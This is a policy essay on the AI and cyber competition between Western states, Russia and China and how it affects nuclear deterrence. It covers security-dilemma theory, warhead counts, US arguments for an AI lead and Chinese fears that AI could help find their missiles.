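# The AI and cyber arms race between Western states, Russia and China, and its effect on nuclear stability

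## What an arms race is and what keeps nuclear rivals from striking first

The United States and its allies, China and Russia are each building military artificial intelligence (AI) and cyber capabilities, partly because they fear a rival will get ahead. Many officials and analysts call this competition an arms race, although some dispute the term. All three camps also have nuclear weapons. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running count kept for the Federation of American Scientists, puts the world total at roughly 12,187 warheads at the start of 2026. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France hold about 96 per cent of them. A change in how these five states spy on, hack or misread one another could therefore change how secure their nuclear forces are. Most of the ideas analysts use to judge that risk come from the Cold War.

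### Arms races and the security dilemma

An arms race is a competition in which rival states build up military capability in response to one another, faster than they otherwise would. A state that replaces worn-out missiles on its own schedule is not racing, however much it spends. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, the nuclear chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, trace nuclear modernisation to ageing equipment, corporate lobbying, media hype, the appetite for new capabilities and the lack of arms control treaties. They think the most important cause may be that every nuclear-armed state wants to be sure it can still retaliate as its adversaries improve their weapons and defences. This last cause is a response to rivals, but most arsenals grow for several of these reasons at once, which makes the motives hard to separate in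 practice.

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) examined why states that want only to be safe still race to arm. In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make a rival less safe and prompt it to respond. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but states seldom have such harmless options. Jervis's example is the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any fleet of that size could also raid a coast, stop a rival's trade or cut off its colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful navy, Britain objected that such a fleet could only be an offensive weapon aimed at Britain. Jervis thought the British were half right, because the German fleet was directed against them, but they overlooked the threat their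 own navy already posed to German trade and colonies.

He explains the trap with a story from Rousseau. If all the hunters in a group stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter would rather have the stag, but one who doubts the others does better to chase a rabbit himself. For states, the best outcome in this story is for everyone to disarm, and the worst is to be disarmed while others are armed. An arms race is only slightly better than the worst outcome, and suspicion alone is enough to cause one. Cooperation is harder in the prisoner's dilemma because each side would most like to arm while the other does not. Arming is therefore the only rational choice in a single round, and cooperation is possible only if the two sides expect to keep dealing with each other indefinitely.

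Jervis argues that the strength of the dilemma depends above all on how much a state would lose if its rival cheated. A state that could survive the cheating can wait to see what its rival does, but one that a surprise attack could destroy has to act on the first ambiguous sign of danger. Leaders also act on how vulnerable they feel, which may differ from how vulnerable they are. Jervis cites the American quarrel over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the US margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Russian lead, while supporters thought a Russian lead would mean almost certain catastrophe. Arguments about AI often depend on a similar estimate of how much harm a rival's lead would do.

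Technology matters too, through the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to defend. Jervis argues that the dilemma weakens when defence has the advantage and when a defensive posture looks different from an offensive one. The most dangerous of the four possible combinations is the one in which attack is easier and nobody can tell a defender's weapons from an attacker's, because even a peaceful state then has reason to arm heavily and strike early. Where defence is easier and also looks different, a peaceful state can protect itself without frightening anyone. But defensive and offensive tools can be hard to tell apart. For example, the owner of software that finds flaws in computer networks can use it to repair one network or to break into another.

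Jervis called this interaction the spiral model. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later examination of his argument, summarizes his claim that states seeking only security can fuel competition and strain their relations. The model does not fit every rivalry. If one side wants conquest, restraint by the other may invite an attack. Much of the disagreement about China and Russia is over whether they seek security or conquest.

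### Why a force that deters can tempt its owner to fire

Nuclear deterrence between two armed rivals rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. If both sides have it, neither can attack without inviting its own destruction. Counterforce attacks threaten this capability because they target an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command system rather than its cities. American planners also speak of damage limitation, which Liang (2026), in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*, describes as a requirement that US forces effectively prevent an enemy's nuclear forces from retaliating against a US first strike. A state with such a capability may see it as insurance, but to its rival it looks like preparation for a first strike, so the security dilemma fully applies.

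Strategists judge a nuclear balance by its crisis stability and its arms-race stability. A balance has crisis stability if neither side would gain, or believe it would gain, by striking first in a crisis. It has arms-race stability if neither side has a strong reason to build up its forces in response to the other. A balance can seem calm for years and still give one side a reason to strike first in a crisis.

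Putting many warheads on each missile can give nuclear rivals a reason to strike first. Suppose two rivals each have 50 missiles in silos, with ten warheads on every missile, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy one silo. In peacetime, each side's 500 warheads are far more than enough to deter the other. In a crisis, though, the side that fires first can destroy all 50 of the other's silos with only ten missiles and keep 40 in reserve. Each leader knows this and knows that the other knows it, so suspicion that the other is about to fire can be enough to start a war that neither wants. If each missile carried only one warhead, an attacker that fired all 50 would destroy 25 silos and have no missiles left, while its rival would still have 25. Neither side would then have the same incentive to strike first, and both would still have enough warheads to deter.

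Real forces are more complicated than this, but the mechanism is a common concern about MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which let one missile carry warheads to several targets. Kristensen and Korda write that one such missile can destroy the missiles in up to ten silos, so leaders may feel pressure in a crisis to launch first to avoid losing many of their most capable weapons.

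The usual remedy is to put missiles on submarines, because a submarine that an enemy cannot find does not have to fire early. The navies that first put nuclear missiles to sea argued that this made for stability. The United States relies heavily on submarines. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026) estimates that about 970 of the country's roughly 1,770 deployed warheads are on submarine-launched missiles, compared with 400 on land-based ones. Submarines do not remove every problem, because one that patrols close to a rival's coast can hit targets there much faster than a missile from another continent. Their value also depends on staying hidden, so technology that made them easier to find would matter a great deal.

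### Warning, command and mixed forces

A missile that survives is useless if nobody can order its launch. Nuclear command and control, often abbreviated NC3, consists of the sensors, communications, people and procedures a state uses to detect a nuclear attack and give a nuclear order. Kristensen and Korda say that AI already has some part in developing and operating many of these systems. They say analysts assume that it is used mainly for support tasks, such as maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, and that it is not yet central to targeting, launch authority or advice in a crisis. Secrecy in all nine nuclear-armed states makes that assumption hard to check.

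A state with vulnerable silos can adopt launch on warning, which means firing its nuclear missiles on evidence of an incoming attack, so that the attacking warheads hit empty silos. Leaders must then decide within minutes, relying on sensors, and they cannot recall a missile launched on a false alarm. SIPRI estimates that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads sit on ballistic missiles at high operational alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. Both governments have insisted for decades that they need this readiness so that a first strike cannot disarm them. China is now developing a similar missile posture.

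Nuclear and conventional forces are entangled when they share networks, satellites or bases, so that an attack on one can look like an attack on the other. Missiles that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, such as China's DF-26 and Russia's Oreshnik, create a similar problem. A state that sees one coming cannot tell which warhead it carries, and a state that bombs the launchers in a conventional war may destroy part of a nuclear force without meaning to. In May 2025 India used conventional weapons to strike Pakistani air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear missions, and both governments took deliberate steps to keep the fighting conventional. The case shows that leaders can manage entanglement, but the conflict lasted only a few days, and Kristensen and Korda still see in it a lasting risk of rapid escalation.

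### Forces and postures in late 2026

The estimates below, from Kristensen and colleagues, are for the start of 2026. Deployed warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational bombers and short-range systems. The stockpile includes deployed warheads and those the military keeps in storage. The total also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

| State | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total |
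|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| Britain | 120 | 225 | 225 |

The US figure for deployed warheads includes about 100 bombs at European bases. The US numbers are based on data the government declassified as recently as 2024, while several other countries' numbers are much less certain.

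These estimates are also becoming harder to check. New START, the 2010 treaty that limited US and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, names two main obstacles to extending it: Russia's war in Ukraine, and American worry that the US arsenal might not suffice as China's grows. The second is a three-sided arms-race problem, because a limit that suits the US and Russia may seem too low to the US once it also considers China's forces. The US and Russia had already stopped exchanging public data on their deployed forces in 2023. Without the treaty's declarations, outsiders no longer have official figures to check their estimates against.

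SIPRI estimates that China's arsenal grew from about 600 warheads in January 2025 to about 620 a year later. In 2022 the US Department of Defense projected about 1,000 operational warheads by 2030. Kristensen and colleagues caution that this depends on how many silos China builds, how many warheads it puts on each missile and how much fissile material it produces. China has built three new silo fields, and in 2025 the Pentagon assessed that it had loaded more than 100 missiles there. China now has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia. It still appears to store the vast majority of its warheads separately from its missiles, and analysts do not think that the missiles in the new fields carry multiple warheads. SIPRI believes the few deployed warheads and an early-warning system still in development are meant to strengthen China's second strike,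 which fits Chinese fears for the survival of their missiles, but American planners see many more targets.

Russia's nuclear programme has gone less well than either Moscow or its rivals expected. Its new heavy missile, the Sarmat, is more than eight years late and has failed in most of its test launches. Five years ago the Pentagon predicted a large increase in Russia's non-strategic weapons, the shorter-range arms for use on or near a battlefield. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, find that this has not happened so far. States often have to make their own plans before they know whether their forecasts of a rival's build-up are right.

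The United States is turning towards limited nuclear options. On 5 August 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told a conference in Omaha that a review of US nuclear strategy was looking for "rationally employable, limited options" that might keep a war from escalating. Liang reports that Colby's argument is about credibility. A president whose only choices are very large strikes may cause a catastrophe out of all proportion to the dispute or, more plausibly, refuse to act. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative research organisation, also argues that more theatre weapons, meaning those for use within one region, would make the threat of limited use more believable and so deter rivals from starting a war. Admiral Richard Correll, who heads US Strategic Command, says that a wider range of launchers would raise the threshold at which an adversary would consider using such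 weapons itself.

How this shift would affect stability is disputed, and the answer may differ between arms races and crises. NBC News reported that the review would give less weight to damage limitation. Colby came close to conceding that the United States cannot escape Chinese retaliation, saying that because both countries have nuclear weapons neither can "absolutely dominate". A retreat from counterforce would give Russia and China less reason to build, and the Arms Control Association (2026) sees it as a possible way to avoid a strategic arms race, though it describes the rest of the shift as an embrace of tactical nuclear warfighting. In a crisis, however, the shift could reduce stability. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026), Correll also wants the new forces to create "ambiguity" about what is actually in a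 region. That ambiguity may deter, but it also closely resembles entanglement.

None of this is settled policy. Colby said he had no change to announce, and he and Correll confirmed the declared US position stands. Under the 2018 and 2022 reviews, the United States might, in extreme circumstances, use nuclear weapons first in response to a non-nuclear strategic attack. Congress has meanwhile paid to reopen missile tubes on Ohio-class submarines and told the Pentagon to plan for more warheads on land-based missiles, so a strategic build-up remains possible. The Pentagon does not intend to publish the review. On 24 November two Democratic senators were still asking for a classified briefing on it, according to Defense Daily's *Markey, Merkley press Hegseth on administration’s tactical nuclear plans*.

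America's European allies are adding forces too, partly because they are less sure of Washington. On 2 March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced what CSIS's *Macron's Île-Longue Speech* calls the first increase in France's warhead numbers since 1992. He also announced a doctrine of "forward deterrence", under which allies would take part in French nuclear exercises and French nuclear-capable aircraft could deploy for short periods to countries such as Germany, Poland and Sweden. The Warsaw research centre OSW (2026) notes that France does not plan to station weapons abroad and has not said how large the increase will be. It may never say, since Macron also ended the publication of French warhead figures. Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile to 260 warheads in 2021, stopped publishing its numbers, and plans to buy 12 American aircraft that can carry nuclear bombs. These forces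 are small beside Russia's 4,400 warheads, but Russian planners have to account for them and now have less information about their size.

### Where the views part

People who disagree about the AI and cyber competition mostly share the concepts above. They part on these points:

- Whether the three camps are building AI and cyber capabilities in response to one another, as in an arms race, or mainly for reasons of their own.
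- How long a lead in AI lasts, and whether its owner can turn it into military power before rivals catch up.
- Whether AI helps cyber attackers more than defenders, and whether cyber attacks make wider war more likely.
- Whether AI could help an attacker find and destroy enough missiles and submarines to threaten a second strike.
- Whether AI in warning and command systems would give leaders more time to decide or less.
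- How much the choices of people and language models (AI systems that produce text) in simulated crises reveal about real ones.
- Whether rivals can agree on restraint, and whether each could check that the others were keeping to it.

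## The case for staying ahead

The Trump administration's declared policy is to keep a lasting lead in AI. In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), three of the president's advisers write that the United States is in a race for global dominance, and that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Breaking Defense read the plan as describing a winner-take-all contest between great powers. "Whoever wins super intelligence, wins," Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, according to *Trump* (2026), an article on the conservative site RedState. Super intelligence, or SI, is the administration's new official name for AI in general, not for a system that surpasses all humans. On 17 November, Trump told South-East Asian leaders that the United States was "leading everybody by a lot" and would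 stay ahead, according to Head Topics' *Trump Touts US Lead in Super Intelligence at ASEAN-US Summit in Manila* (2026).

The reasoning behind these slogans is spread over several official documents and the work of a few analysts. The argument is that AI raises military power across many tasks at once, and that rivals will build it whatever the West does. A state that comes second can be coerced, so a lead deters rivals. Some add that a lead gives the leader time to be careful.

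### From military power to deterrence

In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Charles Ferguson (2026), a technology investor and policy analyst, starts from the drone fighting in Ukraine to explain why AI should matter so much in war. Human officers cannot direct hundreds of thousands of weapons a day, and an attack by 10,000 drones or hypersonic missiles would come too fast for people to answer. AI systems already navigate, find targets and evade defences better than people or older software do. Because chips are now cheap, each drone can carry its own software and depend less on a radio link that an enemy can jam. Weapons without crews can also be smaller, cheaper and disposable. Ferguson owns shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and many AI start-ups, so he stands to profit if AI proves important, though he also blames the technology industry for weakening Western security.

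American defence planners are pursuing a similarly wide range of uses for AI. In a January 2026 strategy memorandum for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered seven "pace-setting projects". They include a competition to find and test new ways of fighting with and against AI, software agents that help manage a battle from campaign planning to strikes, faster simulations, and a scheme to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Another gives three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models. This breadth is central to the case for staying ahead, because better AI, unlike a better missile, might help with most of what an armed force does.

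The claim that rivals will build AI regardless rests partly on its civilian value. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that AI is a general-purpose technology that states want for their economies as much as for their armies, so no government will give up the most capable systems. They also expect China to cheat on any agreement. Ferguson doubts that either Washington or Beijing would accept limits on the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks) while Russia, India, North Korea, Israel and several private companies are also pursuing it. In terms of the prisoner's dilemma, these writers think the other players have already chosen to arm, so American restraint would only bring about the outcome Americans most want to avoid.

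The AI documents contain little about what happens to the state that comes second. The Department of War's *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026) makes a fuller argument, but about military power in general. It warns that if China dominated the Indo-Pacific, it could "effectively veto" American access to the region that will soon produce more than half of the world's output. China would not have to fight for this, because its neighbours and their trading partners would know who would win. The strategy also promises that the United States will never be vulnerable to nuclear blackmail. Applied to AI, the argument would be that a government unsure whether its networks and weapons would work against a better-equipped rival might give way without fighting.

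A lead could deter in more than one way. The defence strategy relies on deterrence by denial, which means convincing an opponent that an attack would fail. The United States would build strong defences along the First Island Chain, the line of islands off China's coast that includes Japan, Taiwan and the Philippines. Dodge and Hochberg want more than denial, and say that moving as fast as possible is the only plausible way to keep "technical overmatch and escalation dominance". A state has escalation dominance if it would come out ahead at every level of a conflict, so that its opponent never gains by escalating.

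Between nuclear powers, the case for a lead is easier to reconcile with crisis stability when the lead serves denial rather than escalation dominance. Denial requires only enough strength to defeat an invasion or a blockade, while escalation dominance also requires an advantage at the nuclear level. A rival with a secure second strike can always do unbearable damage at that level, and Colby came close to admitting this in his August remarks. Better AI would change that only if it helped one side find and destroy the other's nuclear forces, and a rival who feared this would have a reason to fire early.

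### A lead for its own sake and a lead as a margin

Supporters also disagree, often without saying so, about what a lead is for. Some treat it as an end in itself. The action plan opens with Trump's statement that the United States must keep "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". David Sacks, then his adviser on AI, said that the country must win the race to remain the leading economic and military power, according to Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025). In October 2026 Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force to keep the country ahead. Its head, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, has called American leadership in AI the most important national security priority, according to 24 Chasa's *Тръмп*, a Bulgarian news report.

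Hegseth's memorandum shows what this version means in practice. Under the heading "Speed Wins", he writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the effort to make an AI system reliably do what its makers and users intend. He wants the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and he lists testing and certification rules among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding. A board that meets monthly can waive any such requirement that is not set by statute. He does not say how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down.

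In the other version of the argument, a lead is valuable because a country can use some of it for safety work. A country one year ahead of its nearest rival can hold a new model back for three months of testing and still be nine months ahead. If it were only one month ahead, the same tests would put it in second place. A leading country also has something to give up in negotiations, so it can offer terms instead of having to ask for them.

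Among official texts, the action plan's passage on national security risks comes closest to this argument. The White House expects dangers in American models, such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, to be "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess in the near future". Government testers who study American models early can therefore prepare for foreign ones. The plan also acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. It proposes more research on understanding and controlling AI systems, partly so that the armed forces can rely on them.

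A case from April 2026 gives some idea of how seeing a new capability early can help defenders. The American company Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model, Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser. The company gave selected defenders privileged access. Dodge and Hochberg comment that this only delayed the offensive capability and did not contain it, in a part of their essay that they say an AI model largely wrote. The criticism is fair, but delay is the benefit claimed in this version of the argument. Its value depends on how many of the flaws defenders repair before someone else finds them.

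The two versions give opposite advice on whether to give up some of a lead in order to slow down. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to pace the development of new models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him. Trump dismissed the concerns behind the call, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026), although he got the companies to agree to voluntary standards and independent auditors. In November he called demands for a slowdown a hoax that benefits China. OhmyNews' *트럼프 "초지능은 황금"… '데이터센터 규제' 민주당에 반격*, a South Korean report on that remark, adds that the Democrats, who had just won both houses of Congress after campaigning against new data centres, do not want to cede leadership to China either. The wish to stay ahead therefore extends beyond the administration,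 though the preference for speed over caution may not.

### Allies between Washington and its rivals

The action plan also covers American allies, which face the same rivals. The White House wants to sell these allies complete packages of American chips, models and software and to turn the current advantage into "an enduring global alliance". It also expects them to copy American export controls. If they sell China what American firms may not, it proposes to respond with secondary tariffs and a rule that extends US controls to some goods made abroad. An ally that builds its forces on American AI gets the best systems quickly, but it also gives Washington leverage over those forces.

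Meanwhile Washington is offering Europe less protection. In its defence strategy, the Department of War calls Russia a "persistent but manageable" threat and tells European members of NATO to take primary responsibility for their own conventional defence, with "critical but more limited" American support. The department thinks Europe can afford it, since the economies of NATO's other members came to $26 trillion in 2024 against Russia's $2 trillion. For a government in Berlin or Paris, these policies conflict, because relying on American technology makes most sense for a country that can count on American help.

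Ferguson doubts that Europe can manage alone. He names Western Europe and Russia as the two clear losers of the new era. Western Europe has an outdated defence establishment and few drone factories, is weak in AI, and, apart from Britain, has little recent experience of war. It could therefore be vulnerable even to Russia, which he thinks lags badly in every layer of AI technology. He suggests that the European Union and NATO embrace Ukraine, which has battle-tested drone makers and some of the best data in the world for training military AI. This would give them a source of both outside the United States.

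European governments are hedging in different ways. At The Hague in 2025, NATO's members pledged to spend 5 per cent of GDP on defence and security, including 3.5 per cent on core military needs. France is enlarging a nuclear force that it controls, while Britain plans to buy American nuclear-capable aircraft, which would strengthen its tie to NATO but make it more dependent on the United States. These are not AI programmes, but buyers of military AI face the same choice between a system that is ready now and one that no foreign supplier can withhold.

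AI also complicates the American promise to defend its allies, which strategists call extended deterrence. *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), from the Washington research centre CNAS, recommends that the United States consult allies closely on how AI will affect both the nuclear and the conventional sides of that promise. It also supports spending on AI that makes networks and satellites more resilient, because a rival has less reason to attack a system that would survive. Such spending could strengthen the West without threatening anyone's nuclear forces.

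Trump has reportedly announced a joint project with India, Australia and Japan, the United States' partners in the Quad. *Transcript of Trump Press Conference After Asia Summit Trip, November 20, 2026* (tierneyrealnewsnetwork, 2026) lists a "Quad SI accelerator" among the results of a summit in Manila, but gives no budget, purpose or military role for it. The source is a partisan blog's summary of the president's remarks, not a joint statement, so until there is an official text it is weak evidence of what the other three governments have agreed to. According to the same summary, Trump also promised a heavy tax on companies that build data centres overseas. If he means to include data centres in allied countries, the tax would keep more of the computing power those countries rely on inside the United States.

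### What has to be true

Policymakers can base policy on a lead only if they can measure it. Trump says America is far in front, while Ferguson thinks China's AI industry is approaching parity. RedState supports Trump's claim by counting 376 AI data centres in China and between 4,767 and 5,427 data centres in the United States. These counts leave out the size of the buildings, the chips they contain and what the machines are used for. Dodge and Hochberg look at models and the hardware to run them, and judge China to be behind. The White House has asked for regular assessments of how far each country's security services have adopted AI. Adoption is closer to what would matter in a war, but much of the evidence is bound to be secret.

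A lead also has to last long enough for a military to use it. The White House's remark that adversaries will have similar capabilities "in the near future" suggests that its advisers expect the gap in any one capability to close fairly soon. A military that takes years to buy equipment gains little from being months ahead in software, which is why Hegseth emphasizes his 30-day rule so strongly.

Even a long lead in AI may not become military power. The advisers behind the action plan think the main obstacle is now slow adoption by large organisations, no longer the quality of the models. Ferguson thinks that, nuclear weapons aside, military strength will depend on AI and its infrastructure, training data, the capacity to make drones, and the political ability to push change past established interests. He considers the United States strong in AI and combat data but very weak in drones. He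 thinks it should have won its 2026 war with Iran, and lost because it had not equipped itself with large numbers of AI-enabled drones. This is one man's judgment, and nobody can test whether those drones would have changed the result. But Ferguson believes in the importance of AI, and even his account counts against assuming that better models lead directly to victory.

The case depends mainly on rivals responding with caution. Dodge and Hochberg admit that Washington cannot guarantee this, because whether American strength deters China depends on the calculations of its Communist Party. Leaders who know they are behind may decide not to risk a fight, but they may also build more warheads or conclude that it is better to act now than in five years. Evidence of how Chinese and Russian leaders behave as they see the American lead grow or shrink would help show which response is most likely,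 but outsiders cannot observe the lead or the leaders' thinking very well.

### The answer to the charge of provocation

People who favour a lead know the objection that racing provokes the other side, and the US National Defense Strategy answers it directly. It says the United States aims to stop anyone from dominating it or its allies, not to dominate China or "to strangle or humiliate them". It seeks a balance of power that China "can also accept and live under", and proposes wider contacts between the two armed forces to support strategic stability and prevent clashes. In CSIS's *What Does the Trump Administration's New National Defense Strategy Say About China?* (2026), Bonny Lin and Brian Hart note that American officials had given such assurances in private before, but that recent published strategies had not included them.

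Dodge and Hochberg follow the strategist Colin Gray in arguing that arms races are about politics. The United States and China compete because they want different world orders, and they would keep competing even if one of them stopped building. On this view, American AI does not provoke China, which already has political reasons to compete. Dodge and Hochberg dismiss the hope for a "decent peace" expressed in the strategy as "quite without substance".

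It is hard to accept both replies at once. If a fair balance would satisfy China, reassurance is valuable and a drive for dominance could undermine it. If China is set on overturning the present order, reassurance is of little use, but no one can expect an American lead to produce a settled peace either. The administration has not chosen between these two views of China. Hegseth signed the defence strategy, with its promise not to dominate China, two weeks after signing a memorandum on "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". Chinese analysts have to decide which document to believe. Lin and Hart quote a scholar at the China Institute of International Studies who welcomed the "significant softening" of American language but saw no sign that Washington had relaxed its efforts to contain China.

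## The Chinese and Russian case for catching up

The Chinese and Russian governments give more weight to American chips, satellites and missile defences than to American promises not to seek dominance. Both fear that a state too far behind the United States will have to give way to it, and the American case for a lead rests on the same belief. China has a large AI industry and hopes to catch up, while Russia's is small, so it mostly looks for weapons and methods that make American technology matter less.

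### China's plans for drawing level

Chinese strategists divide modern warfare into stages. Mechanized warfare depends on engines and armour, and informationized warfare depends on networks that connect sensors, commanders and weapons. The strategists expect the next stage to be "intelligentized warfare", in which AI sorts sensor data, proposes plans, selects targets and coordinates uncrewed weapons. The side with better AI could act before its opponent understood the situation. China's 2019 defence white paper described this kind of war as on the horizon. The idea appeals to a country that is behind in the current stage because it may be able to skip ahead in the next.

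In its 2017 plan for a new generation of AI, the State Council, China's cabinet, aimed for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It told civilian and military institutions to share their work, and listed command decisions and war games among the military uses of AI. The plan contains almost nothing on nuclear matters beyond a brief reference to security at nuclear power stations, according to *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), a survey for SIPRI.

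AI is also central to the current five-year plan, which calls for the country to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development" (quoted by the American defence website War on the Rocks, 2026). A programme called AI Plus is meant to spread the technology through science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government and international cooperation, according to Cowhig's introduction to a translation in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026). Defence is not on that list, and AI Plus is mostly an economic policy, but China's armed forces can draw on the same companies and engineers.

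Chinese leaders openly say they are behind. Zhu's *AI Empowerment of National Security* quotes President Xi Jinping telling the Politburo that "we must face the gaps squarely, redouble our efforts". The armed forces are already building on Chinese models. In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled a vehicle that uses software from the Chinese company DeepSeek to drive itself on support missions, according to The Japan Times' *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (2025). Chips are a bigger problem. A US commission reported in November 2026 that China's military was seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips, which suggests that Chinese ones do not yet meet its needs.

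### What the security minister fears

In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article on AI in the journal of China's internet regulator. His ministry runs foreign intelligence and the secret police. He calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers", in Cowhig's translation, and lists six risks. The first is to the party's hold on power, because hostile forces can now produce fake videos and political rumours cheaply and in bulk. The next four are cyberattacks, espionage, foreign control of technology and the strain on laws that cannot keep up, and the last is war.

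Chen argues that whoever can use algorithms to sense, judge and strike more precisely will hold the initiative on the battlefield, according to *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*, a report in Singapore's 联合早报. His example is the American and Israeli war with Iran, in which he thinks AI went from a supporting role to a key one. Ferguson drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same war, which he thinks the United States lost because it lacked AI-enabled drones. A Chinese official preparing for the worst has little reason to adopt Ferguson's more comforting reading.

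Chen's cyber warning names two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, and describes a new phase of "fully automated attack and defense, and AI versus AI". Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen does not allege that anyone has used either model against China. Anthropic had presented Mythos as a chance for defenders to repair their software before attackers could exploit it. Some of those repairs will protect Chinese users of the same programs, but Beijing has to trust that Americans report more of the flaws they find than they keep secret.

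Chen's fourth risk is American export controls. Washington describes them as a way to protect a lead, but Chen describes them as a misuse of "national security" to stop other countries from developing. In response, he wants independent Chinese control of key technologies, including chips. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) quotes him as saying that China will "firmly oppose hegemonism and technological barriers". Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’* reports that when Amodei argued that democracies should preserve their lead over China, the party-run *Global Times* called his plan to contain Chinese AI an "unrealistic delusion". Chen wrote nothing about slowing development down, and on that point he and Trump agree.

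### The fear for China's missiles

The most detailed public account of Chinese specialists' views on AI and nuclear war appeared in the New York Times on 23 November 2026. Chris Buckley, the paper's chief China correspondent, reviewed more than 100 recent studies by military and civilian researchers and interviewed experts and former US officials. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that many of the researchers fear AI will help American forces detect, track and destroy Chinese missiles faster. Because China has only about 620 warheads, losing a given number would hurt China more than the same loss would hurt the United States or Russia.

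Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the newspaper that China fears a rapid American strike as soon as any weapon leaves its hiding place or starts to move. 聯合新聞網's *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？*, a Taiwanese report on the review, quotes Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing as saying that China has to consider whether, in an extreme case, the United States might combine AI reconnaissance, precision strikes and missile defence to weaken Chinese retaliation. Each of these capabilities makes the others more useful. A missile defence that could stop only 20 warheads would make little difference against 300, but it might be enough if a first strike had left China with 25.

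The review's most quoted claim comes from two researchers at the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese military's main research institute. They wrote that the United States could cut its nuclear decision process from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to "90 seconds or less" by adding AI and other technologies to its decision systems. They could not have measured this, because nobody in Beijing can time the American command system, and Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine* treats the figure as one of the researchers' scenarios. The official American position in 2022 was that a human would stay "in the loop" for every action critical to a decision on nuclear use, and people need time to think. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, told the Times that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will now shape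 all the information leaders use to decide whether to launch.

Even if the figure were right and the United States could decide to strike a missile in 90 seconds, the weapon would still have to reach it. A warhead launched from the American Midwest takes about half an hour to reach China, and one from a nearby submarine takes perhaps 10 to 15 minutes. A mobile launcher could have moved by then, though American sensors might be able to track it. Faster decisions would matter most to China if the United States already had weapons close by, or if Chinese leaders expected to have time to signal or negotiate before the United States decided.

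In 2018, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University argued that AI could upset the nuclear balance by making retaliation less credible, even if it couldn't destroy a whole arsenal. According to Saalman's summary of their reasoning, leaders who doubt that their mobile launchers will survive come under pressure to fire first or build more dangerous weapons, and the resulting race could push states to deploy unsafe AI. Defenders could attack the enemy's sensors, feed them false images or hide their own forces better, but these steps would also raise the risk of accidental escalation. A government might eventually have to choose between attacking too early and losing the war.

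Some Chinese writing is more optimistic. The same report argued that better reconnaissance could give distrustful governments more reliable information, and that stronger silos could preserve a second-strike capability. A scholar at Dalian Maritime University suggested in 2022 that AI could help check compliance with arms control agreements and reduce false alarms. But two Chinese military institutes warned in 2026 that AI could mislead their own side by amplifying false information, and disrupt decisions all along the chain of command.

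China is pursuing AI for its nuclear forces. Researchers in the Rocket Force, which controls most of the country's nuclear missiles, are studying how AI could help ballistic missiles and hypersonic weapons get past defences. In July 2026, Xi chaired a meeting on military uses of AI, and China tested a long-range missile from a submarine. The New York Times suggested that fear of American AI could make China less willing to limit its arsenal, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026). This is plausible, but AI cannot explain the whole build-up. Xi began expanding the nuclear force about ten years ago, when American missile defences and precision weapons already gave him reason to worry about its survival.

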